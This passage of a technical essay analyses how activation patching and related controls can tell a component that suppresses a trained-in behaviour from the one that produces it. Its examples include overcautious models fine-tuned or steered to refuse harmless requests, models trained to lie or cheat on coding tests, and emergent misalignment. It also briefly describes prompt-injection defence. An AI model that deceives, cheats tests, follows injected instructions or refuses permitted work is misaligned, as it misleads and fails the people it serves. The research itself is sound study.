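What a patch carries can change from a request to an answer between one layer and the next. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) scanned the layers of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on a similar task. After a patch at layer 23, the model still retrieved the answer itself, but a patch at layer 24 almost always carried an answer that the model had already retrieved.

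A researcher could build a pair like this for the always-German model. The default run would ask about the largest planet with the neutral instruction, and the suppressed run would ask about the longest river with "Answer in English". If patching from the default run into the suppressed run produced a German answer about the river, the patch would have carried over the language but not the answer about the planet. It would still be unclear whether the patch had carried a tendency towards German or just the absence of a request for English, because either would make the model answer in German.

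Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model processes much of the request at the question's token positions and then moves the result to the last token. The sudden change around layer 15 would then mark where the result arrives, not where the model computes it. They also found that which heads are involved in retrieval depends on superficial details. For example, one head helped to fetch the city only when the city was Cusco. Heads found with a few questions might therefore not matter for others, even if the layers are the same.

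### What else an instruction changes

An instruction that suppresses a behaviour usually changes other things too, and patching can find the components that respond to those. The prompts in the lying study differ in at least four ways apart from whether the model should lie:

- The honest prompt has a polite tone and asks for helpful, respectful and unbiased answers. One of the lying prompts is an order in capital letters.
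- The honest prompt is about 80 words long, and the shortest lying prompt has five words.
- The main lying prompt gives the model the role of a deceitful artificial intelligence, while several others give it no role at all.
- Most of the lying prompts mention lying or deception, but one only asks the model to swap "True" and "False".

Patching could partly attribute honesty to a head that responds to politeness if that head also affected the answer. Long and colleagues use much better matched prompts. Their truthful and deceptive versions are the same sentences with "honest" replaced by "dishonest", "truthful" by "deceptive" and "correctly" by "incorrectly". Length and tone hardly change, although the role and the mention of deception do.

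Matching the two runs closely makes it easier to tell what the patch has found, but patching can still find the suppressor instead of the behaviour. "Answer in English" and "Answer in writing" differ by one word, and that word is the suppressor. In the override model, the runs match as closely as possible because I is the only component that differs between them, yet patching still misses W.

### When the method does reach the behaviour

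Finding the suppressor is enough for some purposes. If a company only wants to stop the German, it may not matter whether it controls the source of the German or a switch that turns it off. Variengien and Winsor used request-patching to protect models from prompt injection, where text hidden in a document makes a model ignore the user's question. They copied the activation from one trusted question into runs on documents containing a misleading instruction. This raised the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia from 15.5% to 97.5%, although they tested only one type of question.

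A switch is less useful to someone who wants to remove the behaviour permanently. Pandey found that sycophancy fell tenfold from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, which differ in their later training, but the attention heads associated with sycophancy remained.

Finding the suppressor can also help locate the behaviour, as in the gate model. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that instructions work this way. They compared tasks in OLMo 2 models, such as naming an animal's colour and stating whether it can fly. The important attention heads were nearly the same for different instructions in the first few layers, but differed in later ones. They conclude that the model builds a representation of the instruction early on, which selects the later components that handle the question. If "Answer in English" switches off the components that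 write German in the same way, restoring them would bring the German back.

Their evidence for this selection is suggestive, not conclusive, because they traced the strongest attention links in 1-billion-parameter models without intervening on them. They did use patching to study the instruction's representation, copying it into runs where a filler token replaced the instruction. Patching two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that testing one layer at a time can undervalue both. They confirmed this pattern statistically on the ten most effective combinations for each task, which were more likely to show it than combinations chosen at random.

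Patching between a default run and a suppressed run can find a component that produces the behaviour if two conditions hold. The suppressor has to change the component's activation, and restoring that activation has to affect the output while the rest of the suppressor remains in place. W meets both conditions in the gate model but fails the first in the override and reversal models. In a steered run, anything before the steered layer also fails the first condition. A component that meets the first condition can still fail the second, because later layers may suppress the behaviour again after the patch, as they did with Rana's forbidden words.

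No study has tested whether these conditions hold for a behaviour that researchers trained to be always on. The patching scores don't show whether they hold either, because I in the override model and W in the gate model score the same, even though one is only the suppressor and the other is the source of the German. Both have an R of 1, and removing either one lowers the score from 4 to −1.

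## Which controls can tell the suppressor from the behaviour?

To distinguish a component that only cancels the German (I in the override model) from one that produces it (W in the gate model), a researcher needs further runs in which the two would behave differently. Five changes to the experiment can help: replacing the suppressing text, trying several dissimilar suppressors, aiming the same instruction at another behaviour, giving the suppressor to the original model, and deleting components without a suppressor present.

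Researchers have used versions of most of these controls in similar settings, but only argument supports comparing with the original model. None of the studies below applied any of these controls to a behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained to be always on.

### Replacing the instruction with neutral, random or shuffled text

Any text placed before a question changes many activations. To find out which changes come from the request for English, the researcher replaces "Answer in English" with text of the same length that should still let the model answer in German. This could be a neutral instruction, random words, or the original instruction with its words shuffled. A component whose activation changes as much with random words as with the real instruction is responding to extra text in general.

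Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, ran all three kinds of control. Chen's suppressors were soft prefixes, which are short sequences of vectors added before the prompt's word vectors. Chen trained these prefixes, leaving the model's weights unchanged, to turn correct answers about syllogisms into wrong ones, for example by making a model call a valid argument invalid. The prefixes therefore suppressed a correct judgement, not a trained-in behaviour.

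The random prefixes had the same length and norm (overall size) as the learned ones. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, learned prefixes reversed 54–61% of the valid-argument answers and random ones reversed under 1%. Random prefixes had a larger effect in one test with the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, where they reversed 24.0% of the answers, compared with 93.6% for the learned prefixes.

Selection can also make a random control look stronger than it is. For each of two kinds of error, Chen drew 1,000 random prefixes and kept the 20 that did best on a development set. The best prefixes reversed 25% and 50% of the answers on that set, but the chosen 20 averaged only 2.3% and 13.9% on new examples. Neutral phrases selected the same way changed a few answers on the development set and none on the new examples.

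The next table shows how far each kind of prefix moved the score towards the wrong answer. The last three columns give *R* for restoring patches from a run with no prefix into a run with a learned prefix, at a layer near the end of the network.

| Model | Learned prefix | Same vectors, shuffled | Random prefix | R, all prompt tokens | R, answer position | R, syllogism tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
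| Qwen3.6 35B | 13.58 | 4.04 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.43 | 16.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.28 | 1.34 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Shuffling removed most of the effect in Gemma but preserved 87% of it in Qwen3-8B, so a shuffled suppressor can still suppress the behaviour. For example, "English in answer" would probably still get an English answer. The researcher therefore has to check that the model still answers in German when given the control text.

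Restoring only the answer position had almost no effect in two of the models, even though few layers remained. Those layers could still attend to the prefix and its effects at other positions. Similarly, Rana's last layers suppressed the forbidden word again after a patch. The zeros for the syllogism tokens are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model may already have moved the information to later positions by such a late layer.

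A control that works as intended is awkward to patch because it leaves the German unchanged, which puts the denominator of *R* near zero. Chen had a similar problem when the shuffled prefixes for one Gemma task produced no reversals, which left nothing to patch. For the always-German model, it would be better to report the raw change in each component's activation.

Random words can't distinguish the override model from the gate model, because they leave I inactive in both, so both predict the same result. Neutral text can rule out components that respond to any added text, but it can't show whether the remaining ones produce the German.

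### Trying several unlike suppressors

The researcher can also suppress the German in several ways, patch each suppressed run separately, and keep only the components that appear every time. Besides the instruction, the suppressor could be a steering vector, or five example questions with English answers and no instruction.

If each suppressor overrides the German through a different component, the results will have no component in common. If they all switch off W, W will appear in every result. But component I will also appear in every result if all the suppressors act through it, even if it only overrides the German.

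Rewording the same instruction is the weakest version of this control. "Answer in English", "Reply only in English" and "Please use English" all require the model to read an instruction and act on it, so the components they share may only handle instruction-following and play no part in making the model answer in German.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared examples with instructions on about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They averaged each attention head's output over prompts that specified the task successfully. They then inserted this average into a prompt with no useful information about the task and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

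For each model, they listed the 20 heads with the largest effects when the prompt specified the task through examples, and the 20 with the largest effects when it used instructions. The two lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The 8-billion-parameter models have 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average. Four is well above chance, but most of the heads on each list still depended on how the prompt presented the task.

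The cut-off at 20 makes the division look sharper than it is. Davidson and colleagues also took the heads chosen with instructions and used their activations from prompts with examples, which worked better than the opposite combination in most tests. A head missing from one of the lists may therefore still contribute to the task.

For the always-German model, keeping only the components found with every suppressor could discard the source of the behaviour. Suppose patching detects the source 70% of the time with any one suppressor, and the misses are independent. With three suppressors, it appears in all three results only 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. Reporting each component's *R* under every suppressor avoids discarding a component because one suppressor missed it.

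#### Different vectors with similar effects

Steering vectors add another complication, because quite different vectors can have similar effects. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They used seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. No kind clearly steered better than the others, yet vectors computed from the same questions with different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07, almost perpendicular, to 0.86. Steering also moved the model's preference the wrong way on about a third of the test questions.

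Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why behaviour may not single out one vector. For a small steering strength α, the logits change by approximately

change in logits ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that records how each logit responds to a small change in the activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

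J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output. There are infinitely many such vectors, since v₀ can have any length. The argument is only as good as the approximation, and J varies from prompt to prompt, so a v₀ with no effect on one question could have an effect on another.

Their experiments support a weaker claim. They added random perpendicular vectors to v in two models and used classifiers to score the resulting text for traits such as formality. The scores barely changed, with average effects of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But the additions moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v had, so the random vectors did affect the output, mostly in ways that the classifiers didn't measure.

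This matters for patching because v₀ can change later components even if their effects on the output cancel. Patching those components one at a time could give each of them credit. A component that appears with only one of several equally effective vectors is therefore suspect. However, requiring agreement with a steered run excludes any source before the steered layer.

### Aiming the same instruction at another behaviour

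The always-German model also answers in prose by default, and "Answer in verse" has the same form as "Answer in English". The researcher can patch from the neutral run into the verse run and measure how far the answers return to prose. Verse and prose have no obvious pair of words to compare, so the measurement needs a score for whole answers, like the one Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used.

A component that restores both German and prose probably carries out instructions of this form. If it handles instructions in general, it would be I. A component that restores only the German could be W, or equally an override that deals only with language. The control is therefore better at ruling components out than at confirming them.

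This control can also rule out the right component. If all the German answers used in fine-tuning were in prose, training might have strengthened one component that produces both the German and the prose. That component would appear in both experiments, and the researcher would wrongly dismiss it as part of instruction-following.

In their comparison, Davidson and colleagues used a closely related control. They made prompts without information about the task in three ways: by sampling random tokens about as probable as the instruction, by taking passages from Wikipedia, and by using instructions for other tasks. Random text removes any sign that there is a task, while an instruction for another task removes only the information about the particular task. Comparing against other instructions should therefore exclude heads that respond to instructions in general.

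The top heads differed little between the three, although the results with other instructions differed somewhat from the rest. The main results average over all three. In the German case, the equivalent would be to use "Answer in verse" in the default run instead of "Answer in writing". Both runs would then have an instruction that changes the answer, but they would also differ in whether the answer rhymes.

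### Giving the same suppressor to the original model

Before the fine-tuning, the model had no trained tendency to answer English questions in German. Whatever "Answer in English" changes in that model must come from the instruction itself. The researcher can measure this change and subtract it from the change in the fine-tuned model:

D = (suppressed − default, fine-tuned model) − (suppressed − default, original model)

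where each term is the same component's activation on the same question. The patch then undoes only D in the fine-tuned model's suppressed run, instead of copying in the whole default activation.

The override and gate models show what this would achieve. As before, the default run scores 4 and the suppressed run −1. In the original model, W adds nothing. The table also includes a responsive override, in which I cancels whatever W adds and subtracts 1 more. Most rows show how much the component adds to the score. In the gate model, I sends a signal to W and adds nothing itself, so the numbers for I show the strength of that signal.

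| Model | Component | Fine-tuned, default → suppressed | Original, default → suppressed | D | R if D is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | W | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Override | I | 0 → −5 | 0 → −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsive override | W | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsive override | I | 0 → −5 | 0 → −1 | −4 | 0.8 |
| Gate | W | 5 → 0 | 0 → 0 | −5 | 1 |
| Gate | I | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 |

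In the gate model, the subtraction removes the switch and leaves the source, which ordinary patching can't do. In the plain override model, it leaves nothing, which is also useful because the researcher can conclude that the suppressor never changed the source of the German.

The responsive override gives a misleadingly large D because I cancels more in the fine-tuned model, where there is more German to cancel. Undoing D changes I's contribution from −5 to −1, which raises the score from −1 to 3 and gives an *R* of (3 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. A large D therefore shows that a component's response to the instruction depends on the fine-tuning, but not that the component produces the German.

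The instruction may also be redundant in the original model, which already answers English questions in English. If the instruction triggers an override only when there is something to correct, that override will look like a product of the fine-tuning even if it existed before. Zhao and colleagues' safety prompt posed a similar problem at the level of behaviour, because the original model accepted no harmful requests even without the prompt.

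Asking both models the question in German would let the instruction affect both. But the original model would then also use its normal components for answering in German. If the fine-tuning had only strengthened those components, the subtraction would remove part of the behaviour's source.

### Deleting components from the default run

The most direct control is to test a component without the suppressor. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, asks the always-German model ordinary questions, and checks whether it still answers in German.

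In both the override model and the gate model, deleting W ends the preference for German and deleting I changes nothing. Deletion is the only one of the five controls that separates I from W in both models, because it doesn't depend on how either component responds to an instruction.

Pandey did something similar when zeroing the heads associated with sycophancy. But sycophancy varies with the prompt, so the case for using deletion on an always-on behaviour still depends partly on argument.

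Deleting only the components that patching located can show that I is not the source, but it cannot find W in the override model, because patching did not locate W there. To find W, the researcher has to delete every layer in turn, and then every head and feed-forward block in the layers that matter.

Deletion can also point to a component that only passes the German on. F is such a component in the reversal model, and deleting it stops the German just as deleting W does. Comparing with the original model would not reveal F's role either, because F's output goes from 4 to −4 in the fine-tuned model and stays at 0 in the original, giving a D of −8.

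Backup heads cause the opposite error, because the model can keep writing in German after the component responsible is deleted. Deleting groups of components together can reveal this, though larger deletions are also more likely to damage the model.

A deletion that damages the model can look successful. If the model can no longer write sentences, "Der" and "The" may become equally unlikely, which would bring *S* to 0. The researcher should read whole answers and compare the result with that of deleting random, equally large sets of components. Replacing a component's output with its average over the original model's English answers would disturb the model less than setting that output to zero.

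### Which other abilities to check

A test of general knowledge may miss the damage that matters. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) shows this for interventions that make a model refuse harmful requests. The paper calls these interventions activation patching, but the four methods it tests are forms of steering. It uses 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a harmful answer. For each case, it checks whether the steered model also refuses reworded versions of the request, and whether the model still answers ten harmless questions that resemble the request in wording or structure.

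The CAST method steers only when the activations match a chosen pattern. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of harmless neighbouring questions the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the MMLU score fell by 0.52 points and the share of harmless neighbouring questions answered fell by 22.0 points.

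AST, which steers on every prompt, did much worse. In Gemma, it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 18.2% to 87.1%, but cut the answer rate for harmless neighbours from 98.8% to 28.4%. A third method, AdaSteer, refused about as many harmful requests and still answered 86.7% of the harmless ones. The behaviour can therefore be suppressed without most of this damage, and measuring only the suppression would not have shown the difference between the two methods.

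The check should also include cases where the correct answer is the one the researcher is trying to suppress. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) show why in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 always answered that it follows, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. Giving the same answer every time was close to an always-on behaviour on this task, although nobody had set out to train it.

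The steering vector meant to correct the errors was built from the difference between the model's activations on questions it got right and on questions it got wrong. The model always gave the same answer, so the questions it got right were all cases where the statement followed, and the ones it got wrong were all contradictions. The vector could therefore represent the answer label and have nothing to do with reasoning, a problem called the label confound.

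The vector raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to the contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos also applied it to 500 questions of a kind the model already handled well. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly reported a contradiction 298 times. On the original task and three others, adding a constant directly to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering only at the final label corrected every contradiction, while steering only during the written reasoning corrected none.

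However, their claim that weak steering fails to correct the contradictions conflicts with their reported figures, which show perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and a collapse at 1.5, the strength they chose. If those figures are right, a weaker vector might have corrected the errors without the damage.

In Chen's results, adding 2 to the score of the wrong answer reversed 75% of the targeted answers on one task and 78% on the other, without affecting the remaining answers. Simply favouring one answer can therefore reproduce much of what an elaborate suppressor does.

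Comparing "ist" with "is" in the always-German model has the same weakness, because a deletion might make "is" more likely without removing the tendency to answer in German. A good test is to ask questions in German, which the original model would answer in German. If the model now answers German questions in German and English questions in English, the deletion has removed the trained tendency. If it answers German questions in English too, the deletion has either damaged its ability to write German or pushed it towards English.

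### Why a successful edit is weak evidence

Two studies suggest that editing a model at a suspected location is a poor way to confirm that location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact with causal tracing, which disrupts the subject of the sentence with noise and then applies a restoring patch. They then tried to replace each fact using ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward block.

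A stronger tracing effect did not mean a more successful edit, as it should have if the located layer were the best one to edit. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that were closer to what tracing measures. In the closest one, tracing predicted success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. So if editing the weights of W failed to stop the German, this would not prove that the German comes from somewhere else.

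*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that a successful edit doesn't prove much either. To study truthfulness in the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, Wang and Veitch used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Steering these heads with a standard method worked much better than steering random ones, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located there.

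They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets now often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. Five of 24 single heads chosen at random also matched this result. The selected heads' earlier advantage had come largely from the steering method.

Deletion is a stricter test than a trained edit because it only removes something, while a trained edit can add a new behaviour at a place in the model that had nothing to do with the old one. A trained edit that makes the always-German model answer in English may be another suppressor.

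### What each control predicts

The table compares the controls under two hypotheses: that the component found by patching only overrides the German, and that the suppressor switches off the source.

| Control | If the component only overrides the German | If the suppressor switches off the source | How it can mislead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, random or shuffled text | The component doesn't respond | The source and the switch don't respond | The control text may also suppress the German | Published in a similar setting: Chen, on correct judgements |
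| Several unlike suppressors | It appears every time only if all of them use the same override | The source appears every time | All the suppressors may share the same instruction-following components | Published in a similar setting: Davidson and colleagues, on simple tasks |
| Same instruction, another behaviour | A general override appears for both behaviours | The source usually appears only for German | An override specific to language also appears only for German | Published in a related form: Davidson and colleagues, who used instructions for other tasks |
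| Same suppressor, original model | D is 0, unless the override responds to the amount of German | D is large for the source and 0 for the switch | A responsive override looks like the source | Argument only |
| Deletion in the default run | The German continues | The German stops if the source is deleted and continues if the switch is | Components that pass the German on, backups and general damage | Published in a similar setting: Pandey, on sycophancy |

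## What changes if the baseline is the model before fine-tuning?

The model before fine-tuning answers English questions in English without a suppressing instruction, so it can supply the comparison run. A researcher can give the same question to it and to the always-German model, and copy activations from one to the other. The token positions match because the text is identical, and patching can't locate a suppressor because neither run contains one. But the runs also differ in everything else that the fine-tuning changed.

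The evidence is more direct for this baseline than for suppression. Researchers have patched between original and fine-tuned models for several trained-in behaviours, including always answering in German.

A restoring patch now copies an activation from the fine-tuned model into the original one, and a removing patch copies in the other direction. In the formula for *R*, the original model's score replaces the suppressed score.

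### What the three small models predict

Suppose that fine-tuning changed only W, the source of the German, in the override, gate and reversal models. W added nothing before the fine-tuning, so the original model scores 0 in the override and reversal models and −1 in the gate model. The table gives *R* for restoring patches with each baseline:

| Model | W, suppressed baseline | I or F, suppressed baseline | W, original baseline | I or F, original baseline |
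|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the original model as the baseline, W always gets full credit, and I gets none because it is inactive in both runs. But F, which passes on W's signal, still gets full credit in the reversal model. Changing the baseline therefore keeps the suppressor from getting credit, but it doesn't distinguish the source from the components that relay its signal.

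These numbers are also valid only if the original model's F can read W's signal, which is harder to guarantee when the signal comes from another model.

### Copying the KV cache between two models

Loos and Eberle used this baseline with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Their twelve tasks fall into three groups:

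- **Conventions:** always answering in German, writing only in lower case, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for just the final number.
- **Dispositions:** sycophancy, and three versions of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice (medical, financial or about extreme sports) makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too.
- **Capabilities:** extracting data into a fixed format called JSON, semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a tree of labelled parts), and writing Georgian or Hungarian words in phonetic symbols.

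They ran the same prompt through both models and replaced one model's stored keys and values with the other's. They did this for three sets of tokens: every prompt token except the last, every prompt token, and every prompt and answer token as the answer was generated. With the smallest set, the receiving model processes the last prompt token and writes the whole answer with its own weights. Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, and they sampled 20 answers per prompt.

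The conventions mostly transferred with the cache. The original model, with its weights unchanged, answered in German when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and likewise refused harmless requests. Lower case transferred only partly, reaching about 48% in Qwen2.5. The dispositions also largely transferred, but usually only when the patch included the last prompt token. Misalignment was rare even in the fine-tuned model. After training on medical advice, 7.2% of Qwen2.5's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.8% for the original model with the full cache and none without it.

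Semantic parsing and JSON extraction did not transfer, and the phonetic tasks transferred only partly. The opposite patch gave a matching result, as the fine-tuned models lost most of their conventions and dispositions but kept most of their capabilities when they used the original model's cache. When the patch covered every token, however, 17–41% of the semantic parsing answers collapsed into repetition, so the low scores on that task partly reflect damage from the patch. On the tasks where Loos and Eberle had another model judge coherence, patched and unpatched answers both averaged 97–99 out of 100.

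LoRA training may work like steering written into the prompt's activations, which triggers something the original model could already do. Qwen can write German without any fine-tuning, but the labels that the parsing task requires are new to it. German may also transfer easily because an answer that starts in German is likely to continue in it, so the cache may only need to make the first word or two German.

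The split between behaviours and skills may be specific to the cache. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that a skill transferred when the patch replaced activations instead of the cache. Copying 16 directions of the difference between the two models' activations at a single layer gave the original model about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Loos and Eberle also note that caches optimised for the purpose can contain reasoning skills. Their result therefore describes what ordinary fine-tuning writes into the cache, which is less than the cache can hold.

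### The location depends on how the model was trained

The German results changed with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The next table shows the share of German answers from Qwen2.5 when the patch covered every prompt token except the last:

| Fine-tuning | Learning rate | Original model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with original cache |
|---|---|---|---|
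| LoRA | 0.00001 | 78–97% | almost none |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 78–97% | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 78–97% | 86% |
| All weights | 0.00002 | 72% | 92% |
| All weights | 0.00003 | 21% | 97% |

The range of 78–97% covers all the LoRA learning rates. In the first row, the German output depends on how the fine-tuned model processed the prompt. In the last row it hardly does, because the fine-tuned weights produce German in the answer even with the original model's cache. In the rows between, either the fine-tuned model's cache or its weights are enough to produce German.

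Models in the first and last rows both answer nearly everything in German, so a user couldn't tell them apart. Yet an instruction to suppress the German might act on them differently. In the first model it could interfere with what the prompt tokens store, whereas in the last it would have to counteract the altered weights at each new word. This is an inference, since Loos and Eberle didn't try to suppress either model, but it means that a location found in one always-German model may not hold for another.

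Their other limits are small models and narrow tasks. Cache patching also identifies which tokens matter, but not which layers or heads.

### A few tokens carry much of the effect

To find those tokens, Loos and Eberle extended the patch through the text one token at a time. They scored the receiving model's next-word probabilities by

s = D<sub>original</sub> / (D<sub>original</sub> + D<sub>fine-tuned</sub>)

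where each D is the average distance from that model's own probabilities, measured as a KL divergence. The score is 0 when the patched model matches the original and 1 when it matches the fine-tuned one.

In Qwen2.5, the score for German jumped within the default system prompt, at tokens that mark the structure of the chat and at words such as "Qwen". Adding the user's question changed little. The tokens between the question and the answer produced a further rise, especially the last one. This rise was moderate for most conventions and large for the dispositions. Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt, and nearly all its shift came from the tokens just before the answer.

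These tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle infer that fine-tuning stores a behaviour at positions that appear in every example.

They acknowledge a weakness in the score: it also changes when the patched model drifts away from both references. In an invented example, a patched model at distance 1 from the original and 9 from the fine-tuned model scores 0.1. If damage adds 10 to each distance, the score rises to 11/30, or about 0.37, although the patched model is no closer to the fine-tuned one. The jumps in the score mostly agree with the counts of actual behaviour, so damage is unlikely to explain them all.

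### Narrow and broad behaviours depend on different tokens

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different patch. They trained Qwen3 to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests, using a different system prompt for each version of the model. They measured how narrowly each behaviour had generalised:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A behaviour that appears only under its training prompt has high narrowness. An always-on behaviour should score about 0.

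They then applied a removing patch, replacing the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the original model's. They patched either the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or the assistant header, which is the tokens that open the model's own turn. The more narrowly a behaviour had generalised, the more it depended on the system prompt and user marker. Broad behaviours depended more on the assistant header, which is the same whatever the system prompt.

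The cheating model trained with "You are a helpful assistant" is the closest to always on. In another test of that combination, it cheated 69.0% of the time under its training prompt and 69.5% under others. Replacing the assistant header at layer 16 lowered its cheating from 72% to 46%, so a single layer accounted for only about a third of it. Patches had an effect roughly between layers 11 and 19 of 36. Replacing an earlier layer did little, probably because the fine-tuned layers above it could rebuild the behaviour.

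Loos and Eberle summarise related work by Jiachen Zhao and others on the piggyback hypothesis, the idea that emergent misalignment spreads to new subjects through the KV cache. In that work, copying the original model's cache into the fine-tuned model only for the text before the user's question restored alignment. The same patch made a model trained to be terse write long answers again. Keeping the keys and values at the template tokens close to their original values during training also reduced the unwanted spread.

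### What this means for suppressing prompts

These tokens are in the part of the text where a researcher would put a suppressing prompt. Suppose that the always-German model has the default system prompt "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and that much of the German depends on those words. The researcher has three ways to add "Answer in English":

- **Replace the default prompt.** The German might stop because the words that carried it have gone. The default prompt would then have been acting as a trigger, and its tokens would have no counterparts to patch in the suppressed run.
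- **Add the instruction after the default prompt.** The activations on "You are Qwen" are then identical in both runs, so patching those positions has no effect, however much German they carry.
- **Put the instruction first.** Every token of the default prompt now comes after "Answer in English" or its neutral partner, so its activations can differ and patching can test them.

The third option seems best for locating the behaviour, though the unusual position might make the instruction less effective. All of this is untested reasoning, as no one has compared the three arrangements on a model that always answers in German.

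The first option is also a reason to test a supposedly always-on behaviour under several system prompts. Loos and Eberle used the default prompt throughout their main experiments, so part of their model's German may be tied to it. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a behaviour which survives any system prompt would depend more on the assistant header. Wherever the researcher puts the instruction, the header comes after it, so the header's activations can differ between the two runs.

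A difference at the assistant header can still come from the suppressing instruction. The instruction may make the header's activations represent German less strongly, or it may leave that representation intact and add a request for English. Restoring the original activations would bring back German in either case.

### Repairing a model with 17 heads

An informal experiment from August 2026 used the original model to locate a behaviour in attention heads. A researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and divided it into 1,008 parts: 784 heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward blocks. The researcher then searched for parts where restoring the original model's activations made the advice safe without much changing results on a science test. The search selected 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19 of 28.

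The experiment also tried to stop the bad advice in other ways, including two prompts that could serve as suppressors. A separate model judged the answers to 36 new questions without knowing which method had produced them:

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
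| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, safety system prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The 17 heads nearly restored the original model's behaviour. Three examples produced almost as many safe answers, but also nine unsafe ones. The examples would be a better suppressor here than the safety prompt, which failed on most questions. A researcher who used the prompt to make suppressed runs would have to discard about two thirds of them.

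The numbers are small, and the experiment covers one training run per model. In a Llama model, a similar repair raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the researcher adjusted the search. The patch in Qwen also raised the science test score by 4.3, while patching random heads raised it by 0.2, so its effect was more general than repairing medical advice.

The heads that repaired the advice when patched were also not the components that training had changed most. Across components, the size of the weight change and the effect of patching had a rank correlation of −0.17. A component's activation can change because its input changed, even if its own weights hardly did. Some of the 17 heads may therefore only pass on a change made elsewhere, as F does in the reversal model.

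Another part of the experiment shows that a score like *S* can suggest a direction has installed a behaviour when the model's written answers show little of it. Adding the direction for bad advice to the original model lowered its preference for safe multiple-choice answers from +25.1 to −0.2. But 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 without the direction and 12 with a random one.

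### Everything else that training changed

The difference between the two models includes more than the behaviour of interest. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that the difference in activations can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text. Its method runs both models on ordinary web text, subtracts one model's activations from the other's at the first five tokens, and averages the result over 10,000 texts. For a model trained on false facts about baking, converting the average difference into words gives "Cake" and "Culinary".

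The effect appeared in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding the difference back to a fine-tuned model's activations also made its answers resemble the training data in topic and style. Mixing the training data with an equal amount of ordinary text removed the readable trace in a tested model, which suggests the trace comes from training on one narrow subject.

An always-on behaviour should produce a difference between the fine-tuned model and the original on every text, but that difference may also include other constant features of the training data. Loos and Eberle taught their models German with 3,000 machine-translated answers, so the models may also have learned the length and tone of those answers. A patch at the first few tokens would transfer these along with the German.

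One remedy is to use a second fine-tuned model for comparison. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models trained on harmful advice with their original model, and includes a model trained on harmless medical advice as a control. For German, this would mean fine-tuning the original model on the same 3,000 questions with English versions of the answers. Patching between the German and English models would leave out most of the changes common to both kinds of training. This approach requires the training data as well as the original weights.

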